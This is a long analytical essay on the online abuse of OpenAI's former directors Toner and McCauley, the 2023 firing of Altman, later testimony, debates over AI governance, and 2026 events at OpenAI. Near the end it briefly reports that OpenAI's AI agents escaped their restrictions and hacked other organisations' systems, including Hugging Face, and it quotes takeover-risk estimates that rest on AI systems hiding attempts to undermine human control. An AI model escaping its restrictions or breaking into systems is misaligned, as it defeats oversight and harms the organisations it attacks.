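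The content of the abuse seemed to differ between women and men. After setting aside general insults and political hate, the study found that sexist messages made up 13.15% of the remaining hate speech against women and 5.88% of that against men. These were small numbers of messages, 28 against women and 41 against men. One statistical test found no significant difference between the sexes in sexist messages, while another found a clear one.

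We can't estimate from this study how many sexist messages Toner or McCauley received, because journalists post constantly and get replies to what they write, whereas the directors said almost nothing in public. But it suggests that women can face more sexist messages than men even when the total amount of abuse is about equal. The result about politics is also relevant, because "effective altruist" worked much like a party label in the argument over OpenAI. People who disliked the movement had a reason to insult Toner that would have applied to a man with the same ties.

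Other research has found much larger differences. The Los Angeles Times article *As disinformation board's leader, she faced crush of online abuse* mentions a United Nations report on Finland, which found that female politicians received ten times as many abusive messages on Twitter as male politicians. The difference probably depends on the country, the job and what the researchers count as abuse.

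Abuse can also be very unevenly spread among women. In Bailey, Jankowicz and Sobieraj, *Online Abuse and US Politics*, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz describes a study of 13 candidates in the 2020 US election, across six platforms and two months. Kamala Harris received 78% of the 336,000 pieces of abuse and gendered disinformation the researchers tracked. Jankowicz says this was partly because Harris was the most prominent woman in politics at the time. So sexism could have played a part in the attacks on Toner even though few attacks on McCauley are known.

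Jankowicz faced clearly gendered abuse after the US Department of Homeland Security chose her in 2022 to lead its new Disinformation Governance Board, a contested oversight post. The Los Angeles Times reports that she received sexist profanities and emails threatening rape or death, and that a Fox News personality questioned whether she should have taken the job while pregnant. The board also drew legitimate criticism, including worries about free speech. The department paused the board's work after about three weeks and she resigned, though she said the harassment was not the final reason.

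Jankowicz's case resembles Toner's in that real objections to an institution got mixed up with attacks on a woman who worked for it. But the known attacks on Toner and McCauley include nothing like the threats Jankowicz received. This may be partly because Jankowicz has publicly described the messages she received, while the former directors have not.

### A comparison of posts that would settle it

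Researchers would need to compare the share of posts about each director that were abusive, rather than the number, because Toner was in the news more than McCauley and would have received more hostile posts for that reason alone. If, to take invented numbers, 2,000 of 10,000 posts about Toner and 400 of 2,000 posts about D'Angelo were abusive, Toner would have received five times as much abuse, but the rate would be 20% for both.

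They would also need to look at who was posting. *Cross-Partisan Electoral Toxicity on X* (2026), a study of posts and replies from the 2024 US election, found that Democratic-leaning posts attracted more toxic replies than Republican-leaning ones, mainly because Republicans wrote a large majority of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote a minority of the replies to Republican posts. Toner might similarly have received more abuse than D'Angelo because she had more opponents, even if each was no nastier to her than D'Angelo's opponents were to him.

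To find out whether a director's sex affected the tone of posts, researchers could remove names, pronouns and other clues to sex before asking people to rate each post's hostility. Raters would then be less likely to judge the same insult differently because it was about a woman. Separate raters would read the original posts and mark any that mentioned a director's sex, appearance, sexuality, partner or age.

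The comparison would have to include people other than the four directors to separate the effect of sex from that of ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky and Dustin Moskovitz would be useful additions because both are men closely connected with the movement, and both appeared in theories about the firing. They would be an imperfect match, since neither voted. Murati would also help, as a prominent woman at OpenAI without those ties who ended up on Altman's side.

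Getting the posts would be difficult. Jankowicz said in 2025 that social media platforms had either closed or started charging for the interfaces researchers once used to collect data. She had been unable to measure abuse in the 2024 election as well as she had in 2020. X presumably still holds most of the public posts from November 2023.

If the men with ties to effective altruism received abuse at about the same rate as Toner and McCauley, and of much the same kind, the women's beliefs would probably explain more than their sex. If the women were treated clearly worse than those men, after allowing for how prominent each person was in the argument, sexism would be the more likely explanation. If the rates were equal but only the women received comments about their bodies or marriages, the abuse would be gendered in content but not in amount.

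## What happened when the former directors spoke in public

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said little about the firing of Sam Altman until May 2024, when they defended it in public and drew new criticism. Court testimony and internal documents have since supported several of Toner's claims about Altman, but they also show that the directors did little to check their evidence before acting on it. Few prominent people are known to have changed their minds about the board.

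### Toner's first interview

In her first interview, with the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, Toner attributed the firing to a lack of trust and would not describe any incidents. Some journalists lost patience. Al-Sibai wrote in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that "the mystery deepens". *Turmoil at OpenAI* (2023), a short post from The Verge, joked with an expletive that if bosses were fired for talking nonsense, every big American company would need a new one.

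The joke, though flippant, identified a real weakness in Toner's position. Most people have worked for someone they didn't fully trust, so "lack of trust" without an example sounded like an ordinary grievance. Anyone defending the directors had to ask people to take Toner's word against a chief executive whom nearly all his staff had just supported. Critics who already had a theory about her motives could keep it, because she gave no details to contradict it. Kanebridge News reported her denial that safety was the reason right after describing her as "a symbol of tension" between advocates of AI safety and people who put technological progress first.

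### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors had made an outside inquiry a condition of leaving, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article. The two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI announced that the two had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale.

Altman had helped to decide who would run the investigation. Farrow and Marantz quote a text he sent Satya Nadella proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and then "bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified that when Taylor was considered for the board earlier, she worried he would defer to Altman. The subject of an inquiry should not suggest who runs it. But Taylor and Summers later pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt their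 independence.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman. They also found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns.

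Each side could find something to quote in this. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" helped him most, but it probably means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him, not that he had done nothing wrong. Taylor told reporters that there had been "a significant breakdown in trust". Readers who saw only the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's headline, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, could have thought that the inquiry had proved the directors wrong.

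OpenAI published about 800 words on the review but no report. Two years later, people involved told Farrow and Marantz that WilmerHale had never written one. The firm had briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor said these briefings meant there was "no need for a formal written report".

Six anonymous people close to the review alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency, though some of them may simply have wanted a different result. Lawyers who worked on the review called it independent and careful. But Taylor's statement is on the record, and without a written report, outsiders cannot check what the investigators learned about Altman's honesty. This was bad for Toner and McCauley, who felt bound by confidentiality, because the only formal examination of their complaints left the public with a summary written by the company.

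### Toner's claims in May 2024

On Sunday 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley published an opinion article in The Economist. They stood by the firing, citing the board's duty to provide "independent oversight", and argued that governments should regulate AI, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Two days later, The TED AI Show podcast released a long interview in which Toner finally gave examples to explain the firing. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called it a "bombshell".

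Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, compared her claims with the public evidence available at the time.

| Toner's claim | The LessWrong author's conclusion |
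|---|---|
| The directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter | True, but serious only if Altman broke a rule or expectation the board had set |
| Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he constantly claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI | No public example of Altman claiming this; OpenAI says he had no personal stake in the fund |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Possibly serious, but Toner gave no details |
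| He lied to other directors to get her off the board | Serious if true, but the evidence is far from decisive |
| Two executives told the board of "psychological abuse" and said Altman should not lead the company | Disputed, with no documents to settle it |
| All four directors concluded that they could not believe him | They probably did; whether they were right is another matter |
| He would have undermined the board if he had known its plans | Plausible, but most people resist being fired |
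| Staff supported him partly out of fear, loyalty and self-interest | Surely true in part |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had fired him | False |
| Managers at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to fire him | Needs more evidence |
| The directors' personalities were not the problem | Unproven; a 40% chance that personality differences explain most of the conflict |

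The author ended up thinking slightly better of Altman and trusting Toner's assessment slightly less, mainly because she had produced no "smoking gun" and had got his departure from Y Combinator wrong. She could have avoided that mistake, because Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, had already told the Wall Street Journal that "fired" was the wrong word. After the interview, Graham explained that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Some readers replied that telling someone to give up another job or leave is still a way of firing him.

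Looking for one decisive piece of evidence is a poor way to test a complaint about a pattern, as the author partly conceded. To use invented numbers, if a director notices five doubtful statements and each independently has an 80% chance of an innocent explanation, the chance that all five are innocent is about 33%. The directors' evidence was not fully independent, because much of it came through Mira Murati, so their case was weaker than this calculation suggests. But a board that depends on its chief executive for information can reasonably lose trust in him without catching him in one major lie.

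WilmerHale produced no written report, according to Farrow and Marantz. This greatly weakens another argument in the LessWrong evaluation, that at least five people had presumably read the report and still wanted Altman in charge. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

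### The replies to Toner

The day after the podcast, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May, rejecting the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. Citing WilmerHale, they denied that a safety concern had led to the firing. They also described Altman as "highly forthcoming", a phrase Business Insider quoted in the headline of *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024).

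Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers had answered an argument nobody was making. The old board had complained about Altman's candour, not an immediate danger, and WilmerHale had confirmed the loss of trust. Taylor and Summers omitted that finding, though Taylor had announced it to reporters less than three months earlier.

Marcus is right about the omission, which was serious. He is less convincing when he says that Taylor and Summers invented the safety argument. One of Toner's examples concerned safety processes, and her article with McCauley had pointed to the departure of senior safety staff, so the new directors had some reason to discuss safety. Marcus also calls Taylor and Summers's article an "unfair attack on Toner". It used the evidence selectively and unfairly, but the known passages dispute her account of events and do not insult her.

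The anonymous post on X, which had about 200,000 views, was cruder. The poster disputed the claim that the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, arguing that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already available to programmers. Marcus replied that a tool for programmers is not the same as the chatbot that went viral. The poster's point suggests that Altman didn't need to warn the board, but it doesn't show that Toner lied about how she heard. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point without accusing anyone, writing that he was confused about why the release was "such a big deal".

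The poster also denied ever hearing Altman say that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. Marcus cited Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate: "I have no equity in OpenAI." Neither was quite right. Having no equity is narrower than having no financial interest, but Altman's statement could easily mislead people. Farrow and Marantz report that he had an indirect stake, which he has called insignificant, through a Y Combinator fund.

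In the most personal part of the post, the poster accused Toner of "outright lying". She had said on the podcast that the directors did not want OpenAI to fall apart, and the poster contrasted this with her earlier remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The two statements are compatible, because a director can want a company to survive and still think that its mission might, in an extreme case, require letting it fail. The directors also gave way when the staff threatened to leave, which supports what Toner said about their wishes.

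Most of the anonymous post was criticism, since the poster gave reasons that readers could check. The charge of lying was a personal attack, because the quotations did not support it. Marcus also went too far when he called the poster and the two directors "proxies" for Altman and said the post was not in good faith, without knowing who had written it.

### What the documents and testimony added

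In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit, including partial depositions of Toner and McCauley. Heath (2026) mentions in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. He may have misjudged the risk to the company, but he had a strong financial reason not to remove Altman.

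Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's secret memos, one on Altman and one on Greg Brockman. Sutskever and like-minded colleagues had gathered about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, some photographed with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. The memo about Altman opens with a list of his alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". Farrow and Marantz agree with the LessWrong author that no single piece of evidence is conclusive. They found many smaller alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might dismiss.

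Their article gave details to support the claim about safety processes, which Toner had left vague. At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. After the meeting, an employee told McCauley that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

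According to Sutskever's memo, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety panel's approval. When she asked Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati testified that the two men's accounts did not match and that, to be safe, she had made sure the model went through the board, apparently meaning the safety panel. If so, the model did get a safety review, though Altman may still have given a false reason for skipping it.

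The claim that Altman lied to get Toner off the board has become more specific. In 2024, the LessWrong post noted that Toner was the only named person who had made it. In their coverage of her deposition, Field and Lopatto (2026) report an account in which Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director denied having said so. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A misunderstanding could explain any single conversation, but it is harder to believe that misunderstandings explain all of them.

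Even Toner's claim that Altman was fired from Y Combinator can no longer be called simply false. Farrow and Marantz report that Graham privately told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Altman maintains that nobody fired him. "Fired" was still too strong for the evidence Toner had, but she was closer to the truth than the LessWrong verdict suggests.

The same evidence made the directors' preparation look worse. Field and Lopatto report that the board had not looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Sutskever's memo named several colleagues the directors might want to interview, but he testified that he did not know whether anyone had done so. He also said the experience had taught him the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A few more conversations before removing Altman could have strengthened the directors' case or exposed its weak points.

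Sutskever said in his deposition that the directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, with Anthropic's leaders taking over. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director and himself as "very unhappy about it". Toner disputed his account on social media after the deposition came out, Marketing AI Institute reports. In her testimony, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

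This is the best new evidence for people who suspected that Toner's ties to Anthropic had influenced her. It is fair to ask why a director would consider handing the company to a competitor. But Sutskever said the talks took place in the day or two after the firing and ended "extremely briefly". He also recalled no opposition from D'Angelo or McCauley. The talks show that the directors would consider a merger in an emergency, but they don't show that the directors fired Altman to bring one about.

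Farrow and Marantz also report, citing one person who knew about the conversation, that Altman told Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to use against her and others who had opposed him. Altman says he does not recall this. They also write that Chris Lehane urged Altman to run an aggressive social-media campaign, and that Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, passed criticism of the board to Kara Swisher.

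The four directors are the most obvious "others", so this is the closest thing to evidence that someone planned to attack them personally. But it depends on one unnamed person, and nobody has linked a particular post or rumour about Toner or McCauley to such a plan. Passing criticism to a journalist is also ordinary public relations. Still, it makes an organised effort more plausible than it would be based on the released text messages alone.

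### Who changed their minds

Murati has moved furthest towards the directors' account. After signing the letter calling for Altman's return, she said through a lawyer that claims she had supported the board's actions were "flat wrong". In 2026, she told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also testified that the problems continued after his return, according to Robertson and colleagues. But she has not said that the board was right to fire him, and she still faults the way it did so.

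Sutskever's position has become clearer, though it may not have changed much. His lawyer once called it "categorically false" that he had approached the board about Altman, but Toner later contradicted this under oath. Sutskever had wanted to fire Altman, but he came to regret the firing, kept silent about his memos, and publicly praised Altman's leadership when he left OpenAI in May 2024, so outsiders understandably misjudged his role.

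Marcus, who was already sympathetic to Toner, wrote that the article by Taylor and Summers had made him "lose confidence" in the new board.

Others have not changed their minds. Ron Conway, an investor who had called the directors a "rogue board", told Farrow and Marantz that OpenAI's success made it "hard to argue with the numbers". Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, described the old board to them as "J.V. people who've never done anything", meaning a school's second team. She was almost as critical of Altman, who she thought believed too much in his own sales pitches. Her remark about the board is as dismissive as anything the critics wrote in 2023, and just as inaccurate about D'Angelo and Sutskever.

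The 2026 trial gave Toner and McCauley their largest audience in two years, but Musk's lawyers used Toner's testimony to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). McCauley told the court that employees had copied Altman's dishonesty until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought Musk was mainly trying to remind the world that Altman was untrustworthy. Lopatto also reported that during Altman's cross-examination, the judge wanted the lawyers to move on after they had spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar.

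People who disliked Musk could therefore unfairly dismiss the two women's testimony as part of his campaign, even though Toner had made similar claims on the podcast two years earlier. Ortutay and O'Brien describe online jokes about the trial, but those were about Altman's time at OpenAI. No known report describes a new wave of abuse against the former directors.

### Whether the evidence about Altman changes the picture of the abuse

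Given the evidence that Altman misled the board, people who said the directors had fired him for nothing were probably wrong, but they could not have known this because the directors would not explain themselves. Complaints about haste and secrecy have held up well, since WilmerHale, Sutskever and Murati have all supported at least part of them.

None of this affects whether the abuse was acceptable. If new documents proved that Altman had never misled anyone, the directors would have sacked an honest man on bad evidence, and people would be entitled to condemn them very harshly. But there would still be no evidence that Toner worked for the Chinese government, and calling her crazy would still be an insult rather than an argument about what she did.

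## How the episode changed talk about safety-minded boards

The directors' defeat started an argument about safety-minded governance, meaning arrangements that let a board or outside body put AI safety ahead of a company's commercial interests. Some investors and commentators concluded that people who fear an AI catastrophe make bad directors. Toner and McCauley concluded that a board cannot hold out against investors and staff, so governments must regulate AI companies. Others thought the board had good reasons for firing Altman but explained them terribly. People would probably have drawn these conclusions even without the abuse, and there is very little evidence that it had a separate effect.

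### The case against worried directors

Within days, Khosla wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the firing illustrated his view that "the wrong boards can damage companies". He described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so he had money at stake as well as experience. The technology writer James Ball mainly criticised OpenAI's management structure as unworkable, but Fortune noted that his critique began under the heading "It all starts with effective altruism".

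The newsletter essay *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* said the weekend had awakened Silicon Valley to a wider class of people who were "policy-obsessed, panic-oriented, and fantasy-prone", and who went by names such as "safetyists", "decels" and "doomers". The Daily Beast, which also blamed ideology for the firing, wrote that critics compare effective altruism to a "dangerous cult".

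The serious part of this argument is that OpenAI's directors were unaccountable on paper, because they chose their own successors and no shareholder could vote them out. The same is true of many nonprofit boards, whatever their members believe. In practice, staff and investors forced out three of the four directors within five days, faster than most shareholders could have.

Khosla's preference for founder-led companies doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to be able to dismiss a founder who misleads people. The lesson also depends on the assumption that fear of AI caused the firing, but the evidence points mainly to a loss of trust in Altman.

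### The case for regulation

Soon after Altman's return, the legal website Lawfare published an article telling regulators that meaningful self-regulation, "especially through clever corporate forms", was a "chimera".

Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article from late 2023, was angrier. It argued that the nonprofit had been unable to withstand "raw money power", and blamed a "conspiracy of extremely rich people" who disliked the board's decision. Altman's texts, released later, do show him working closely with Microsoft's executives. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was powerful only because hundreds of employees, most of them presumably not extremely rich, were prepared to accept it.

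Toner and McCauley made the best-known version of the argument in The Economist on 26 May 2024. They described OpenAI as a bold experiment in putting the public good before profit. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes them as concluding from their experience that "even with every advantage" this kind of self-governance "will not suffice". Business Insider reports that they wanted third-party regulation to hold AI companies accountable, though they also warned about badly designed laws.

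The argument depends on OpenAI's board having been unusually well protected. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its investors had agreed in writing to put the mission first. If that board couldn't make a dismissal last, a board at an ordinary company would presumably be even less able to.

The directors may have lost because of how they acted rather than OpenAI's governance structure. They didn't warn Microsoft, prepare the staff or explain themselves, so OpenAI is a poor test of what a well-prepared board could do. Toner and McCauley also had a personal reason to blame the structure. Within days, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had replaced them, disputed their account of events.

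One reply to this objection is that a safeguard for a potentially catastrophic technology shouldn't work only when a few part-time directors handle a crisis perfectly. I find this a persuasive reason not to rely on boards alone, but it doesn't show that boards are useless.

In autumn 2024, another Lawfare article used the same failure to argue for stronger protections inside companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The article argued that supporters of self-regulation had to learn from OpenAI's board if they wanted to be taken seriously. It proposed borrowing from independent US agencies, whose leaders Congress has often protected from dismissal without good cause, and changing the incentives of people responsible for safety.

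Protection from removal might have reassured Toner, whom Altman had allegedly tried to remove from the board in October 2023. It would not have helped the four directors in November, who already held a majority and whom nobody could legally dismiss. They gave way because most of the staff were threatening to leave. Changing the staff's incentives might have helped more, since many employees expected to sell shares within weeks.

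Unlike a company's bylaws, a law can apply to several companies at once. If the same legal safety rules had covered OpenAI and Microsoft, employees could not have escaped them by changing employers. Microsoft's offer would still have threatened OpenAI's survival, but the public's protection would have depended less on where the researchers worked.

Governments can give way to pressure too. SB 1047 had passed California's legislature by a large margin before Newsom vetoed it, saying it did too little about smaller models. In *Sad times for AI safety*, the computer scientist Aaronson called this explanation disingenuous and recalled that many observers had expected Newsom to serve his political ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. Aaronson supported the bill, so he may have been too quick to dismiss Newsom's reasons. Even so, Toner and McCauley's proposal moves the contest with commercial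 interests from a boardroom to a legislature, where those interests can still win.

### Good reasons, badly explained

The view that the board had a good case but presented it badly has gained support as more evidence has come out. Ronan Farrow, whose reporting in 2026 supported many of the directors' complaints about Altman, also faulted their strategy and lack of transparency. In autumn 2024, just after OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company became public, Aaronson wrote that the old board looked "100% vindicated" to many people.

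That plan supported the fear that commercial interests would outweigh the nonprofit's mission. But it was weaker evidence that the board had been right to fire Altman, because the directors had accused him of a lack of candour, not of planning to restructure the company. Their defeat also removed some of the people most likely to resist the change. Someone could therefore argue that the directors helped bring about what they had feared.

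This lesson is compatible with the case for regulation, since a board might need both a better plan and better laws. But someone who blames the board's communication would tell the next board to gather first-hand evidence, decide what it can say publicly and speak to key staff before acting, while someone who blames the structure would expect a board that did all this to lose anyway.

The crisis also became a general management lesson. After Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retold OpenAI's story from Karen Hao's book about the company. The article's questions, which of a leader's abilities a company depends on and how well it has prepared to lose them, would apply to a company in any industry.

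### How effective altruists responded

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Fermi–Dirac Distribution responded to the deal for Altman's return by asking for a postmortem from the movement's perspective. The user wrote that effective altruism had just lost two board seats at "arguably the most important company of the century" after "several days of embarrassment".

The post's original title referred to "EAs" being out of the board, and people immediately objected that it was tribal. One commenter suggested naming Toner and McCauley instead. Another thought the title implied that effective altruists wanted "some of our own on the inside", when they should want anyone who could resist commercial pressure. The poster changed the title, partly because Larry Summers had once said he liked effective altruism.

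Others defended the original wording. One pointed out that the two women also sat on the boards of important organisations in the movement, so their performance at OpenAI mattered to those organisations too. The same commenter thought the directors, by staying silent, had in effect given up defending themselves in public.

One commenter thought that "we at least were the good guys", because a chief executive shouldn't control the board that oversees him. Another replied that the word "we" treated the directors as representatives of all effective altruists, when nobody knew how many agreed with them. The second commenter also predicted that the firing would backfire by giving AI safety a bad name and strengthening the less cautious people at OpenAI. This commenter was willing to call the directors good guys "as concerned humans" but bad guys "as board members".

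Another commenter speculated that the directors had planned the crisis, threatening OpenAI with collapse to negotiate a more safety-conscious board. The commenter later found this increasingly unlikely, partly because the board had produced no evidence of wrongdoing. WilmerHale's finding that the directors hadn't expected the firing to destabilise the company counts strongly against this theory.

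These people worried about being identified with the board but disagreed on whether to defend it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a disciplined movement carrying out a coup. Elon Musk's lawsuit and journalists have since revealed much of what a postmortem would have covered, but neither examined how the movement chose or advised people who sat on powerful boards.

### The label in later policy arguments

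In March 2024, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was in line for a post at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Opponents of his appointment objected to his ties to effective altruism. Two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that staff were threatening to resign, and staff reportedly feared that those ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed his hiring.

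A policy expert at the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's main tasks. The government appointed him the following month. VentureBeat's article mentions Sam Bankman-Fried as a reason for the movement's bad reputation, but not OpenAI's board.

Later that year, Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* attacked the California bill partly through one of its sponsors, which it called the "Effective Altruism-based" Center for AI Safety. The article also raised an objection that deserves an answer regardless of who helped draft the bill. It claimed that holding developers liable for crimes other people committed with their models would gradually kill off the most advanced open-source AI, whose makers can't control what users do with it.

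By October 2026, the accusation had widened from a few directors or one sponsor to a campaign across the industry. In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article's main target was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than a thousand AI company employees had signed in July.

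The article traces links between effective altruism and two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. For example, it notes that the head of one had used the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and had been a director at a philanthropic organisation that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Such links are a fair subject for reporting, and advocacy groups do coordinate open letters, but the links don't show that the movement told employees of rival companies what to think. Critics of Toner had likewise inferred control from acquaintance when they connected her with Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky.

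The effective altruism label was already a liability before the firing, though the firing probably made it more familiar. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. A commenter in the Fermi–Dirac Distribution thread also cited press reports that, shortly before Altman's removal, people had talked with Sutskever about pushing Toner out, partly so that the press wouldn't paint them as "a bunch of effective altruists". If those reports are right, the movement's reputation was already affecting who could sit on OpenAI's board. Brian Armstrong's 2023 remark about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" therefore doesn't fully explain these later attacks.

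Clear examples of someone citing the 2023 board to argue against a particular bill or appointee are hard to find. Arguments that cite the board's failure as a reason for stronger oversight are better documented. Toner and McCauley made this argument, as did both Lawfare articles.

In a 2025 letter to regulators opposing OpenAI's restructuring, former employees asked for transparency and for the nonprofit to keep control. According to Fortune, they pointed out that OpenAI's own leaders had stressed the importance of these safeguards in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit, and that the new business would have the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark about where some of them work may have been relevant to their motives, but it didn't answer their argument about control.

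### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business after the October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

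In September 2026, Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and this committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded a research centre to study whether AI systems could threaten the people who make them.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He reasoned that AI may soon be able to automate AI research, which could make systems improve very quickly, and that current training methods may reward systems for undermining human control and hiding it.

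Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He was encouraged that other directors and the company's leaders took the problem seriously. But he said joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can check.

He has continued to speak bluntly since joining. By November, he was putting the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind.

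A director who believes this and sits on a committee that can block a release has formal power, but Kolter's public remarks don't show how he or the committee has used it. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and got into other organisations' computer systems.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the most serious of the incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI and was examining the hack from outside.

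NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three fired employees of repeatedly breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

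Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within their job mandates during an investigation whose rules OpenAI was still inventing. Balesni said he had been talking to board members and senior executives about a joint commitment between AI companies, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

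Each gave a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said a manager told him it was for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

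*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. Employers often have legal grounds for saying little about a dismissal, but outsiders can't tell from a general accusation whether the three team members broke a sensible rule, broke an unclear one or annoyed someone by doing their jobs.

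Some later reporting is less favourable to the three. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. People use that setting both to hide misconduct and to keep legitimate conversations from leaking, so it doesn't establish what the three shared. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to explain what they had shared and why it justified dismissal, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026).

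The dismissals revived the argument for regulation. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two colleagues accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour. Days earlier, the company had signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with outside evaluators, a promise President Trump called "morally binding". Koch supports AI whistleblowers for a living, and he and his colleagues treat the three researchers' account as broadly right. Their more general point, that a voluntary system lets a company decide what outsiders see, doesn't depend on that account.

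Korbak, Wang and Balesni ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence that employees had posted in support of Altman. But they did not compare their dismissals with the events of 2023.

### Whether abuse deterred anyone

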